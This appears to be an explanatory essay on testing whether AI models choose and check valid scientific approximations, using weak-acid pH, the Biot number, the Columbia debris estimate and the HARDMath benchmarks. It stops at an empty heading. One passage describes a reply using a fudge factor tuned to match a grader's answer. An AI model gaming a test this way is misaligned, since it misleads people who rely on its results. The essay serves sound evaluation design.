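# Testing whether AI models choose and justify valid scientific approximations

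## What an approximation is and what a test of its use must measure

An approximation is a method or formula that its user knows is inexact but uses anyway, because the error should be small enough for the purpose. Scientists and engineers rarely solve the full equations for a problem. They drop small terms, treat a moving gas as if its density were constant, or assume that a whole lump of metal has a single temperature. This makes the answer slightly wrong but much easier to compute. Whether the error is small enough depends on the case, and scientists spend much of their training learning how to check.

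Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now do a lot of this work. People give them homework problems, design estimates and entire simulation projects. A model that reproduces common approximations without regard to their limits can give a fluent, well-organized answer with an error nobody has checked. This risk is the reason to test whether models choose approximations that hold and can show why they hold. Such testing is difficult because a model can skip parts of the job and often still arrive at the same final number.

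### Approximation, assumption, idealization

An approximation usually rests on a simplifying assumption, a statement about the system, such as "the density is constant", that makes the easier method possible. An approximation's range of validity, which physicists often call a regime, is the set of conditions under which its error stays acceptably small. Many quantities also have a standard formula, the commonly taught approximate formula, which is accurate inside its range of validity but may be badly off outside it.

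In *Approximation and Idealization*, the philosopher of science John Norton (2012) declines to say how small an error must be to be acceptable. He points out that a 10% error can be a good result in one context and a gross mismatch in another. A formula therefore has no range of validity until someone names a tolerance, and a test question that asks whether a formula applies is incomplete unless it indicates the accuracy wanted.

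Norton's main purpose is to separate approximation from idealization. On his account an approximation is an inexact description of the real system, while an idealization is a second system, real or imaginary, whose properties roughly match those of the first. He uses a body of unit mass that falls from rest against weak air resistance. With g for gravity and k for the friction coefficient, its speed after time t is

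v(t) = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + …

The first term alone, v = gt, is an approximation when it is used as a rough description of the real body. An imaginary body falling through a vacuum, for which v = gt is exactly true, is an idealization. The first omitted term determines the approximation's range of validity. It shows that gt is too high by a fraction of about kt/2, so the error is 5% when kt reaches 0.1.

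An approximation does not always have an idealization behind it. Norton's example is a colony of bacteria whose growth follows an exponential law. The law is never exact, because bacteria come in whole numbers, but it becomes more accurate as the colony gets larger. Even so, an infinitely large colony would not obey the law perfectly, because the law would then only equate infinity with infinity. In other cases the idealization supplies the reason for the approximation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* describes a physicist who drops a friction term because the system is, ideally, frictionless. Someone still has to show that the real system is close enough to the frictionless one, so a test of an AI model can mostly treat approximation and idealization together.

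### A weak acid, worked through

Acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, is a weak acid, which means that only some of its molecules ionise (split into a hydrogen ion H⁺ and an acetate ion) in water. Here HA stands for the whole molecule, A⁻ stands for acetate, and square brackets mean concentrations in moles per litre. At equilibrium the ratio [H⁺][A⁻]/[HA] equals a constant, Ka, which eCampusOntario's *Ionization Constants of Weak Acids* lists as 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ for acetic acid at 25 °C.

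Suppose a chemist dissolves C moles of the acid in a litre of water, and x moles of it ionise. Then [H⁺] and [A⁻] both equal x, what remains of the acid is C − x, and

x² / (C − x) = Ka, or x² + Ka·x − Ka·C = 0.

This is a quadratic equation with one positive root:

x = (−Ka + √(Ka² + 4·Ka·C)) / 2.

The shortcut is to notice that x is usually tiny beside C. If C − x is nearly C, the equation shrinks to x² = Ka·C, and

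[H⁺] ≈ √(Ka·C).

The simplifying assumption is that nearly all of the acid stays whole. (It even has an idealization in Norton's sense: an imaginary solution in which a fresh acid molecule replaces each one that ionises, so that [HA] never falls below C.)

Here is how the shortcut performs at three concentrations. The pH is minus the base-10 logarithm of [H⁺], and the ionised share is the shortcut's value of x/C.

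| C (mol/L) | [H⁺], shortcut | [H⁺], quadratic | Shortcut too high by | Ionised share | pH, shortcut | pH, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.342 × 10⁻³ | 1.333 × 10⁻³ | 0.7% | 1.3% | 2.87 | 2.88 |
| 0.001 | 1.342 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.255 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.9% | 13% | 3.87 | 3.90 |
| 0.0001 | 4.243 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.437 × 10⁻⁵ | 23% | 42% | 4.37 | 4.46 |

The acid, the constant and the formula are the same in every row. Only the dilution changes, and as it increases, the shortcut's accuracy falls from excellent to poor.

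Chemistry students learn to catch this with the 5% rule. Chemistry LibreTexts' *Finding the pH of weak Acids, Bases, and Salts* gives the usual advice that the approximation is not justified if the first estimate of x is more than 5% of the concentration from which x is subtracted. Because x is not known beforehand, the student assumes it is small, calculates it, and then checks whether it is. The estimate is 1.3% of the concentration at 0.1 mol/L, so the approximation is justified there, but at 0.0001 mol/L it is 42%, which is far over the limit.

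This check works, even though it uses a number that depends on the assumption being tested, because the shortcut always overestimates x. The true x² is Ka·(C − x), which is less than the shortcut's Ka·C. If the overestimate is below 5% of C, so is the true value. Not all other approximations have this guarantee, and without it, a check that uses an inaccurate number can pass when it should fail.

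When the check fails, the chemist can solve the quadratic or substitute the first x into √(Ka·(C − x)) to get a new one, repeating as needed. Colby College (2019) uses this second method in its course notes for the 0.001 mol/L solution, where x drops from 1.34 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ on the second pass. At 0.0001 mol/L the method takes more passes. In units of 10⁻⁵, the successive values are 4.24, 3.22, 3.49, 3.42 and 3.44, converging on 3.437.

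The 5% rule seems sensible because it limits the error from the approximation to roughly the uncertainty already in the data. For small x, the error in [H⁺] is about half the ionised share, so the rule keeps that error to about 2.5%. Chemistry LibreTexts warns that tabulated values of Ka are good to ±5% at best. Since x is proportional to the square root of Ka, that uncertainty also changes the answer by about 2.5%.

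The 5% rule is still a convention, and there are others. The Colby notes include a rule of thumb that a student can apply in advance, which is to use the shortcut if C is at least 100 times Ka. (Engineers have advance checks too, such as the Biot number, which indicates whether a cooling solid can be treated as having one temperature.) For acetic acid, the 100-times rule allows the shortcut from 0.0018 mol/L upward, whereas the 5% rule allows it only from 0.0072 mol/L. A solution of 0.005 mol/L therefore passes the first rule and fails the second, because the rules set different tolerances, though neither is wrong. In *Visualization of Validity Ranges for Acid Approximations* (2023), Limpanuparb and Ho criticized the teaching of such approximations in textbooks when hardly anyone has properly defined their ranges of validity, and mapped the error for every combination of concentration and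 Ka.

The quadratic is an approximation too. It leaves out the hydrogen ions that water itself releases. A notebook on Wolfram Cloud, which accompanies the work of Limpanuparb and Ho, gives the fuller equation, a cubic in which Kw (10⁻¹⁴) is the ionisation constant of water:

[H⁺]³ + Ka[H⁺]² − (Ka·C + Kw)[H⁺] − Ka·Kw = 0.

At 0.0001 mol/L the extra terms make no visible difference, but at 10⁻⁷ mol/L they change the answer. The quadratic gives a pH just above 7, which would mean that adding acid made the water slightly alkaline, while the cubic gives 6.79. Checking a limiting case, an extreme setting whose answer is known, reveals the error without solving the cubic. As the acid becomes more dilute, the pH must approach 7, the pH of pure water, but the quadratic gives a pH that rises past 7 without limit. The square-root shortcut fails at higher concentrations than the quadratic does. Below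 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ mol/L, it predicts more hydrogen ions than there were acid molecules to supply them.

### Five things that can come apart

A tester who asks a language model for the pH of 0.0001 mol/L acetic acid could look for any of the following.

- Choosing a method. The model might start from the square root or go straight to the quadratic.
- Checking the method's conditions, here by comparing x with C against some limit.
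- Replacing the method when the check fails.
- Stating the assumption, so that a reader can see that the answer depends on [HA] being close to C.
- Acting on the check, so that its outcome governs the answer the reader receives.

*A Detailed Characterization of the Expert Problem-Solving Process in Science and Engineering* (2020) makes a similar distinction for human experts. It breaks their work into 29 decisions, and counts reflecting on one's assumptions separately from judging whether the solution is any good. It also observes that classroom problems tend to state the assumptions or make them obvious. If so, a model could do very well on such problems with little practice in finding assumptions for itself.

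Replies to the acid question can do some of the five without the others. The plainest failure is to make a reasonable first choice, calculate √(Ka·C), and report pH 4.37 without doing anything further. A reply that adds "assuming x is small compared with C" has stated its assumption but not checked it. This is arguably worse for a hurried reader, who may mistake the statement for a check. Another reply might check the assumption, find that x/C is 42%, and note that this breaks the 5% rule, but fail to act on the result and still give 4.37.

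Replacing the shortcut and acting on the check are the two easiest to confuse. A reply might find the 42%, run one round of successive approximation and stop at 3.22 × 10⁻⁵. It has acted on its check but only half replaced the shortcut, and its result is 6% too low. Another reply might give a pH of 4.37 but warn that the shortcut fails here and that the true pH must be somewhat higher. It has also acted on its check, though it hasn't replaced the shortcut, and its answer would be good enough for some purposes.

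A model may also solve the quadratic from the start, as Chemistry LibreTexts notes many people with an equation solver do. It then doesn't need the 5% rule, and a grader who requires the rule would wrongly mark it down. A fair test has to give credit for avoiding an approximation as well as for checking one.

A tester can also ask directly whether an approximation is valid, for example whether x can be neglected in a 0.0001 mol/L solution. The model's answer is a validity judgement, an explicit statement of whether a given formula or assumption applies. Such a question tests checking on its own, but it also prompts the model to check. A model could judge correctly when asked and still use the shortcut when asked only for the pH.

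### Why the final number says so little

At 0.1 mol/L the shortcut gives pH 2.87 and the quadratic gives 2.88. Both round to 2.9, so to one decimal place a model that checked the assumption and one that never considered it give the same answer. The answers can match even when the check fails. Chemistry LibreTexts' *Solving Equilibrium Problems* uses the example of hydrofluoric acid at 1.0 mol/L, which is 2.6% ionised. That passes a 5% limit but fails a 1% limit, so under the stricter limit the student has to solve the quadratic, even though both methods give pH 1.59.

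Even a harder case can fail to expose the difference. At 0.0001 mol/L, the approximation gives a hydrogen ion concentration that is 23% too high, but because pH is logarithmic, the resulting pH of 4.37 is within about 2% of the correct value. A grading program that accepts anything within 5% would pass that answer, but it would fail the same reply if the question had asked for [H⁺]. A wrong number is no clearer as evidence, since a model can check the assumption, switch to the quadratic and then make an arithmetic mistake.

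A tester can detect blind use of an approximation by posing two versions of the same problem, an inside problem where the approximate formula holds and an outside problem where it does not. Acetic acid at 0.1 and 0.0001 mol/L works as a pair if the tester asks for [H⁺]. Correct answers to both rule out blind use of the formula, but the model may have solved the full quadratic equation each time without checking whether the approximation was valid. To find out whether it checked, the tester still has to read the working.

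Another kind of test problem is the flawed twin, a copy of a solvable problem with one value or premise changed so that the situation it describes is impossible. For example, a tester might tell a model that a 0.1 mol/L acetic acid solution has a pH of 0.5 and ask for Ka. That pH requires 0.32 mol/L of hydrogen ions, about three times what the acid could release if every molecule dissociated. The model should reject this, meaning that it declines to answer the problem as posed. Declining a valid problem is a false alarm. Testers need to count both correct rejections and false alarms, because a model that declined every problem would score perfectly on the flawed twins.

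An unphysical correction, or fudge factor, is a number tuned to make results match a test rather than derived from the theory. For example, multiplying the shortcut's result by 0.81 gives the correct [H⁺] at 0.0001 mol/L, but the factor has no basis in the chemistry. At 0.1 mol/L, it turns a good answer into one that is 18% too low. A grader who sees only the result at 0.0001 mol/L will give it full marks.

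Stated assumptions help with all of this if they are detailed enough. In an exercise in *Solving Equilibrium Problems*, students must find the pH of an ammonia solution, state their assumptions and keep the error from each within 5%. An assumption record is a fuller version that lists each assumption behind a result, the reason for it and the check made on it. For the 0.1 mol/L acid solution, the entry could be: "[HA] taken as C because the acid is weak; x/C = 1.3%, within the 5% limit."

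### Benchmarks, answer keys, thinking mode and agents

Most testing of language models uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for scoring the replies, so that testers can compare many models on the same problems. A benchmark grades each reply against a reference answer, called the answer key. For the dilute acid, the key might be "pH 4.46, within 0.02", and a short program can do the grading. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes automated benchmarks as a common measurement tool that is useful when time or expertise is short, but says they cannot serve every aim of an evaluation. A program that compares a number with a key can detect a bad choice of method if the tolerance is tight enough, but it cannot detect whether the reply includes a check or a stated assumption. A person or a second model has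 to read the reply to judge those.

The answer key can also be wrong. If its writer used the square root, the key will list 4.37, and a grader with a tolerance of 0.02 will fail every model that noticed the problem. Keys for questions about approximation need the same checks as the replies.

Many current models have a thinking mode, in which they write out extended reasoning before they answer. A model can use this reasoning to try the shortcut, find the 42% and start again. The tester then has two texts to grade, the reasoning and the answer. If the check appears in the reasoning and the answer is only "4.46", the model has checked, replaced and acted, but someone who reads only the answer can't tell what it rests on. The tester has to decide, preferably before seeing the results, whether to give credit for stating the assumption in that case.

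An agent is a language model that runs tools, such as code or simulation software, over many steps. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on AI evaluation, leaves agents largely to other guides because they raise extra questions about how reliably the agent performs, how testers design the software around the model, and how they set up the closed environment in which it works. An approximation that would be a readable line in a written solution may, in an agent's work, be one function in a program, written early on and called thousands of times. For example, an agent asked to plot the pH of acetic acid from 0.1 mol/L down to 10⁻⁷ mol/L could use a function that returns √(Ka·C) for [H⁺]. The curve would be smooth and plausible, but [H⁺] would be nearly exact at 0.1 mol/L and more than eight times too high at 10⁻⁷ mol/L. Unless the code compares x with C, the plot won't show where the formula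 stopped working.

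## How engineers justify a simplification: a cooling solid and the Columbia debris estimate

A chemist who doubts the shortcut for a weak acid can solve the quadratic and calculate the error. Engineers can rarely do the same, because the full equations for a real machine can take weeks of computing or need data that nobody has. They often have to justify a simplification without knowing the exact answer. For a hot solid cooling in a fluid, there is a standard check that works well most of the time but has a gap that engineers usually ignore. When NASA engineers estimated the damage to the space shuttle Columbia in January 2003, their tool gave a worrying result, and they set it aside for unsound reasons.

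### One temperature for a whole ball

Suppose someone drops a hot ball into a stream of cool air. A full description would give the temperature at every point in the ball and the air, along with the air's motion. Engineers usually simplify this with the lumped-capacitance model, in which the whole ball has a single temperature T at each moment.

An energy balance then gives T. The ball has volume V, surface area A, density ρ and specific heat c (the heat that warms one kilogram by one degree), and the air far away stays at T∞. Heat leaves the surface at a rate hA(T − T∞), where h, the heat transfer coefficient, measures how readily the moving air takes heat from each square metre. All of that heat comes out of the ball, so

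ρcV · dT/dt = −hA(T − T∞).

If h is constant and the ball starts at Ti, the solution is

(T − T∞) / (Ti − T∞) = e^(−t/τ), with τ = ρcV / (hA).

After a time τ, 37% of the initial temperature gap is left.

The ball's thermal conductivity, k, appears nowhere in this. A copper ball and a plastic ball with the same heat capacity would get exactly the same curve. To find out whether that matters, an engineer estimates what the model left out, which is the temperature difference inside the ball. Let L = V/A, which for a ball is a sixth of the diameter. Each square metre of surface passes a heat flow of h(T − T∞), and to drive that flow through a thickness of about L, the material needs an internal temperature difference of roughly h(T − T∞)L/k. Dividing by the gap between ball and air gives the Biot number:

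Bi = hL / k.

If Bi is small, the temperature differences inside the ball are small compared with the difference between the ball and the air, so a single temperature describes the ball reasonably well. Standard textbooks accept the model when Bi is at most 0.1, though typically with a vague qualifier such as "usually", according to *Mathematical Modeling and Error Estimation for the Thermal Dunking Problem* (Guo, Kaneko and colleagues, 2025).

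Take two balls 3 cm across, one of carbon steel and one of acrylic plastic, in an air stream with h = 50 W/(m²·K). L is 5 mm for both. With typical round values for the materials:

| | Steel | Acrylic |
|---|---|---|
| Conductivity k, W/(m·K) | 50 | 0.2 |
| Heat capacity by volume ρc, MJ/(m³·K) | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Biot number | 0.005 | 1.25 |
| τ from the lumped model | 370 s | 170 s |

The steel ball is under the limit by a factor of 20, and the acrylic ball is over it by a factor of 12. If the acrylic ball starts at 100 °C in air at 20 °C, the lumped model predicts that it will be at 49 °C after 170 seconds. The exact solution of the heat equation for a sphere, with the same constant h, gives an average of 63 °C, about 14 °C higher. In that solution, the centre is still at 92 °C and the surface has cooled to 44 °C.

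These two balls would make a good pair of test problems for a language model, one inside the approximation's valid range and one outside it, because the wording differs only in the name of a material. The tester would have to specify which length goes into the Biot number, though. Guo and colleagues mostly use the diameter, which for a ball gives a number six times larger than the textbook length does. A ball with a Biot number of 0.05 on the textbook length has one of 0.3 on the diameter, so someone who mixes the two conventions can reject a valid approximation.

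### What the Biot number leaves out

Guo and colleagues began with the full description, in which the fluid's flow and the heat in both the fluid and the solid are all coupled at the surface. They reduced it step by step to the single equation above and found that the reduction needs two assumptions. The first is that the solid has a uniform temperature. The second, which they call time scale separation, is that the flow around the solid settles down long before the solid has cooled much, so h can be treated as constant. The Biot number tests only the first assumption.

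For that assumption they derived a limit on the error. As a fraction of the initial temperature gap, the error in the average temperature is at most

φ · Bi / e, plus smaller terms of order Bi²,

where e is 2.718 and φ is a number that depends on the solid's shape and make-up and on how unevenly the fluid cools its surface. The reasoning is fairly simple in outline. When Bi is small, the true average also decays almost exponentially, but a little more slowly than the model predicts, at a rate of (1 − φ·Bi)/τ instead of 1/τ. Two such curves are furthest apart at about t = τ, and there the difference is φ·Bi/e.

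For a uniform ball cooled evenly, φ is 0.6, so the textbook limit of 0.1 corresponds to an error of about 2% of the initial gap, and the steel ball's error is about 0.1%. The rule is normally stated without a tolerance, and this calculation supplies one. An engineer who needs the average to within 0.5% should use a limit nearer 0.02.

The same limit allows very different errors for other solids. In two-dimensional examples, φ was 0.5 for an evenly cooled disc, 1.0 for a triangle, and 5.5 for a triangle that lost heat only from the part of its edge above the centre. At a Biot number of 0.01, the error bound is 0.2% for the disc and 2% for the partly cooled triangle. At 0.1, the bound for the partly cooled triangle would be about 20%, which is too large to trust a first-order formula, but both shapes would still pass the textbook test.

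Engineers usually can't calculate φ exactly, because that requires a map of the cooling over the whole surface and sometimes of the material inside. Guo and colleagues therefore also derived an upper limit on φ that requires only the shape and two overall measures of unevenness. In most of their unevenly cooled examples, this limit was two to four times the true value, which is loose but errs on the safe side.

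The more serious gap is in the assumption about time scales. Guo and colleagues simulated fluid flowing across a long cylinder and varied the ratio of the fluid's heat capacity per unit volume to the solid's, keeping the other inputs fixed. The Biot numbers here are calculated with the textbook length, and the error includes only the part caused by treating the heat transfer coefficient h as constant in time.

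| Heat capacity of fluid ÷ solid | Biot number | Error from constant h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0033 | 0.017 | 0.5% |
| 0.0132 | 0.017 | 1.0% |
| 0.1056 | 0.016 | 4.1% |
| 1 | 0.018 | 14.2% |

The Biot number hardly changes between rows and is always at least five times below the limit, yet the error in the last row is 14% of the initial gap. The Biot number contains h and k but neither heat capacity, so it does not reflect changes in them. The solid's cooling time in the last row was only about four times the time the fluid took to flow past it. In this problem, that ratio had to be about 300 or more to keep the error under 1%.

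The error arises because h starts very high, while cold fluid is still touching the hot surface, and then falls. If the solid cools slowly, this early burst of heat loss makes little difference. If the fluid stores about as much heat per litre as the solid, the solid loses much of its heat during the burst and then cools more slowly than expected.

A ratio near 1 occurs in routine work such as quenching small steel parts in water. With typical material values, the ratio is about 1.1 for steel in water, compared with about 0.0003 for steel in air. The 14% does not apply directly to quenching, because the simulated fluid moved slowly and had the Prandtl number of air (a measure of how a fluid spreads momentum compared with heat). Faster flow would help to separate the time scales. Still, a language model asked only to "check the Biot number" would get full marks for a check that cannot detect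 this problem, so a better question would also ask what else must be true for the simplification to be valid.

The value of h also introduces error. Engineers normally take it from empirical correlations, which are formulas fitted to experiments on simple shapes. Guo and colleagues put the accuracy of these correlations at 10–20%. An error of that size in h shifts the predicted temperature by up to about 4–7% of the initial gap. For the steel ball, this is far more than the 0.1% error from assuming a single temperature, so replacing the lumped model with a detailed calculation of heat flow inside the ball would remove only the smaller error.

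Guo and colleagues also checked their own results using methods that are standard among experts. They looked at limiting cases. For a uniform ball, their formula gives the 0.6 that Gockenbach and Schmidtke had derived earlier, and for a disc, their software returned the known value of 0.5. They also ran convergence tests, repeating simulations on finer grids to see whether the answer stopped changing. When they compared heat transfer across fluids and solids, they counted a run as settled only when averages over longer and longer stretches of it differed by less than 0.5%.

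They also list what their reference model omits, including thermal radiation, natural convection (flow caused by the heat itself) and changes in material properties with temperature. They call this model the "truth model", but it is only a better approximation, like the quadratic for the weak acid.

### A tile equation and a block of foam

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the foam breached the wing's leading edge near a panel of reinforced carbon-carbon, a heat-resistant material. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, superheated air came through the breach and melted the aluminium structure behind it. The shuttle broke up and all seven astronauts died.

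By the day after launch, NASA knew about the strike from film. A group of engineers, the Debris Assessment Team, had to estimate the damage without being able to see it. For the heat-resistant tiles on the shuttle's underside, they used Crater, an equation that predicts how deep debris will penetrate a tile. Engineers had fitted it to impact tests and normally used it for small debris, such as bits of ice from the tank.

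The test pieces had a volume of about 3 cubic inches, roughly that of a golf ball. The team estimated the foam's volume at up to 1,920 cubic inches (about 31 litres), or 640 times as much. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later thought 400 times was more accurate. These ratios correspond to a factor of seven or eight in length, and no test had used a piece close to either estimated size.

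Crater predicted damage deep enough to expose the aluminium airframe to extreme heat and possibly cause a burn-through during re-entry. The engineers discounted this prediction because Crater had overestimated penetration in the calibration tests. Its equation also left out the lower part of each tile, which is denser and much stronger than the fragile outer layer. They judged that the real damage would be less severe, and assumed that the foam had not gone through the shuttle's skin.

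The argument from the calibration tests is the weaker of the two because it extrapolates from small pieces, whose damage Crater overestimates, to a piece hundreds of times larger. Nobody had tested whether the overestimate persists at that size. The argument from the dense layer is better because it identifies a neglected effect and gets its direction right, but it doesn't include an estimate of the effect's size. In the weak acid example, the chemist can say both that the shortcut overestimates x and by how much.

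The Columbia engineers did reflect on Crater's assumptions, but they gave the most weight to factors that made its prediction too high. They gave much less weight to the assumption that could have made it too low, which was that an equation fitted to golf-ball-sized pieces still works for a 31-litre block.

The wing's leading edge, where the fatal damage occurred, got less attention. The team analyzed it with a similar equation, which engineers had calibrated with ice in 1984. The equation indicated that debris hitting at more than 15 degrees would penetrate. A separate analysis of the foam's possible paths gave 15 strike regions and angles, only one of which was on the leading edge, at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the team extrapolated from the ice tests and concluded that foam would not penetrate at angles up to 21 degrees.

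That is a qualitative argument for a quantitative conclusion, and the new threshold matched the angle of the one scenario in question. A less dense piece does less damage at a given size and speed, but a large piece of foam won't necessarily do less damage than a small piece of ice, because the larger piece can carry more energy. Some engineers were uncomfortable with the extrapolation, but the team did no further analysis of the leading edge.

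### How the caveats got lost

The team presented its findings on 24 January. One slide had the heading "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", which would have reassured anyone who read no further. The engineers did state the limit of their tool, but in the least prominent place on the slide, the lines at the bottom. There they gave the two volumes, 1,920 and 3 cubic inches, and noted that the flight condition was significantly outside the test database.

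Don McCormack, who managed the mission's engineering support room, then summarized the findings aloud for the Mission Management Team, which made decisions during the flight. The managers concluded from this that there would be no burn-through. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the assumptions and uncertainty in the leading-edge analysis were "never fully presented" to the support room or the management team.

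The managers also relied on an approximation. They treated this strike as similar to earlier ones, in which foam had come off the tank without causing a disaster. On 21 January Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, recalled that the case for flying after one such loss had been that foam of that density would do no damage. The same day she wrote in an email, "Rationale was lousy then and still is." The earlier piece was somewhat similar in size, but it had hit a booster rocket rather than the wing. The Board notes that the managers did not examine this difference. An approximation based on past flights also has a range of validity, which depends on where the foam hits as well as how big it is.

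The engineers agreed that any extrapolation from old tests would remain highly uncertain until they had better photographs of the wing. Several of them tried to get photographs from the military, but NASA never obtained any. The engineers had done the equivalent of the check in the acid problem and knew that the method was outside its range, but this did not determine what happened next.

The Board rightly concluded that NASA's tools, including Crater, were inadequate for evaluating debris damage to the shuttle's heat protection (findings reprinted by Spaceflight Now). But Crater could still have helped if engineers had used it more carefully. They could fairly have summarised the evidence on the tiles as "We don't know, and our only calculation predicts a possible burn-through", which would have been a strong reason to ask for photographs.

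### Putting the limits in writing

NASA later wrote rules for this kind of work, partly in response to the Board's findings. The current revision, NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), has 43 requirements. Many concern project management, but several bear directly on approximations. The people responsible for a model must

- record its assumptions, with the reason for each and its consequences for the intended use;
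- record both the limits within which the model functions and the narrower range over which tests have shown that its results match reality;
- label any result from outside the tested range with the type of limit exceeded, how far the input exceeded it, and an assessment of what this does to the result;
- warn decision makers explicitly when a use violates the model's assumptions or limits, with at least a qualitative estimate of the effect;
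- report the uncertainty in the result as a number or a description, or else state clearly that no estimate exists.

NASA distinguishes the limits within which a model functions from the range over which it has been tested. Outside the tested range but within those limits, a model returns an ordinary-looking number that nobody has compared with reality. Crater did this for the foam, and the lumped-capacitance model does it for the acrylic ball. NASA allows such use but requires engineers to say they are doing it. Allowing it seems right, since engineers sometimes have nothing better.

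NASA also recommends, but does not require, recording estimates of numerical error, including the error from using too coarse a grid or stopping an iterative calculation too early. It makes the same recommendation for passing on dissenting technical opinions about whether the results are credible, which would have given the engineers who disliked the extrapolation from ice to foam a place to say so.

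The standard has weaknesses. It requires teams to assess and report quality but sets no minimum level, and a project can drop requirements if NASA's technical authority approves. A team could also fill in every record and still reason badly. The Columbia engineers gave written reasons for discounting Crater, and an entry reading "prediction conservative, based on calibration tests" would have looked reasonable. Someone still has to check whether the stated reason applies to the case at hand.

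A language model can be graded the same way. A tester could give it a fitted equation, the range of the data behind it and an input far outside that range, then check whether the reply labels the result as an extrapolation. The grader would also need to check whether any caveat changed the conclusion and whether a busy reader would notice it, because the Columbia slide also had a caveat. For the foam, a proper label would have stated the factor of 640 and how it affected the prediction. Nobody had assessed that effect, so the label should have said it was unknown.

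## What existing physics, mathematics and engineering benchmarks measure

Test questions rarely require the solver to choose a method for a case that none of their methods covers, as the Columbia engineers had to. The question writer usually names the approximation, or describes the conditions so plainly that only one makes sense, and the solver then has to carry it out. A benchmark score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the question writer or the solver chose the approximation.

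In the best-known physics and mathematics benchmarks, the author mostly chooses the approximation, because a computer can grade an approximate answer only if the author has decided in advance which one counts as right. That decision takes much of the choice away from the solver.

### Deciding which term to drop

A common way to simplify an equation that contains a very small or very large number is the method of dominant balance. The solver guesses that two terms are much bigger than the rest, drops the rest, solves what remains, and then puts the solution back in to see whether the dropped terms really were small. Take

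εx² + x − 1 = 0,

where ε is a small positive number. There are three pairs of terms to try.

- Keeping x − 1 = 0 gives x = 1. The dropped term, εx², is then equal to ε, which is small beside 1, so the guess holds.
- Keeping εx² + x = 0 gives x = −1/ε. The dropped term has size 1 and the other two have size 1/ε, so this guess holds too.
- Keeping εx² − 1 = 0 gives x = ±1/√ε. The dropped term, x, is now larger than the terms that the solver kept, so the guess contradicts itself.

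At ε = 0.01 the surviving estimates are 1 and −100, and the exact roots are 0.990 and −100.990. At ε = 1 the exact roots are 0.618 and −1.618. The estimate of 1 is then 62% too high, and the check shows that the dropped term is as big as the other two at x = 1. With a tolerance of 10%, the estimate of 1 is good up to ε = 0.11.

A solver can also improve the estimate by writing x = 1 + δ and keeping only the first power of δ, which gives δ = −ε/(1 + 2ε). The corrected root is right to five decimal places at ε = 0.01, but at ε = 1 it is 0.667, which is 8% too high.

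The weak-acid equation, x² + Ka·x − Ka·C = 0, is the same quadratic in different variables. Substituting x = Cy, where y is the share of the acid that ionises, gives εy² + y − 1 = 0, with ε = C/Ka. The chemist's square-root shortcut is the third balance, which works for large ε but fails for small ε. The rule that C should be at least 100 times Ka means that ε should be at least 100. For acetic acid, ε is about 5,600 at 0.1 mol/L but only 5.6 at 0.0001 mol/L, which is neither large nor small.

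### Approximations that a computer can grade

*HARDMATH* (Fan, Martinson and colleagues, 2024) is a set of problems modelled on a graduate course in asymptotic methods, which give approximations that become exact in some limit. The researchers used programs to generate 1,426 problems with worked solutions, and wrote 40 word problems by hand. To check the answer key, they compared each approximate solution with a numerical one at points in every regime, and kept a problem only if the error was below 10%.

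A typical problem is to find all the roots of a polynomial for small positive ε and for large positive ε. The regimes are given, and the solver has to find the balances that hold in each. OpenAI's GPT-4 most often failed by setting up the balance wrongly and considering only the leading term. After seeing five worked examples, it mostly set up balances correctly but missed some of them. For εx⁸ + x⁴ − 1 = 0 with small ε, one model's answer listed the four roots of size 1 but left out the four large ones. The same mistake on the quadratic would give the root 1 but miss the root −100.

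The integrals leave more to the solver, who has to work out what the regimes are. The sample problem asks for the area under

1 / (ε + 2x⁶ + 2x⁹ + 5x¹¹ + 5x¹³)

from x = 0 to x = 56. The worked solution treats the area as a rectangle of height 1/ε, whose width is the value of x at which the polynomial equals ε. For small ε the term 2x⁶ sets the width, and for large ε it is 5x¹³. If ε is so large that the width would pass 56, the area is simply 56/ε.

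However, the printed answer for the middle regime is wrong. It combines the coefficient of the x¹³ term with the exponent from the x⁶ term, and at ε = 5 × 10¹³ it gives an area about 15 times too large. Comparing a formula with numerical values at a few points can miss this kind of error if the points are near the edge of the regime, where the wrong formula is still fairly close.

In 2024, GPT-4 scored 43.8% on a test subset of 366 problems when given five worked examples. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 62.3%. GPT-4 scored only 28.1% on the word problems, though Fan and colleagues gave it no hints there. The word problems leave the model no more choice than the other problems do. One describes the density of fish along a path in a lake, then gives the integral to approximate.

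*HARDMath2* (Roggeveen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the sequel to *HARDMath*, contains 211 problems, many of them written by students in a Harvard course. Each student had to write at least one problem a week that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash could not solve. Students also submitted a numerical check of each solution, and classmates verified it.

A program then graded the models' answers. It replaced every variable in the model's formula and the key with a random number between 1 and 2, then compared the results. This tests whether two formulas agree, not whether an approximation is good. For the root near 1 of the quadratic, 1 − ε and 1 − ε/(1 + 2ε) are both correct to first order in ε. At ε = 1.5 they equal −0.5 and 0.625, so the program would accept only the one in the key, even if the other was more accurate. The students ran into this problem early on, when they asked for an expansion without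 saying how many terms they wanted. They learned to specify the order, a decision a researcher would normally have to make alone.

What remains for the solver can still be demanding. One problem is to solve

εy″ − xy′ + x³y = 0

between x = 0 and x = 1 for very small ε, with y fixed at both ends. Dropping the first term gives a simple solution that fits the value at x = 0 but generally misses the one at x = 1. Close to x = 1, in a strip roughly ε wide, y changes so steeply that the dropped term matters again. The solver has to notice this, find a second approximation for the strip and join the two. That is a real judgement of validity, even though the author has named the limit.

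The students also found models simplifying without justification. In a problem about a travelling wave, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the wave's speed to make an awkward term vanish, but the equation's coefficients fixed the speed for the wave shape the model later used.

Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking had the best score at the time, 60.1%, and OpenAI's o3 scored 52.5%. Later models do so well on related physics benchmarks that these 2025 scores are a poor guide to current ability.

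### Answer keys that left out an assumption

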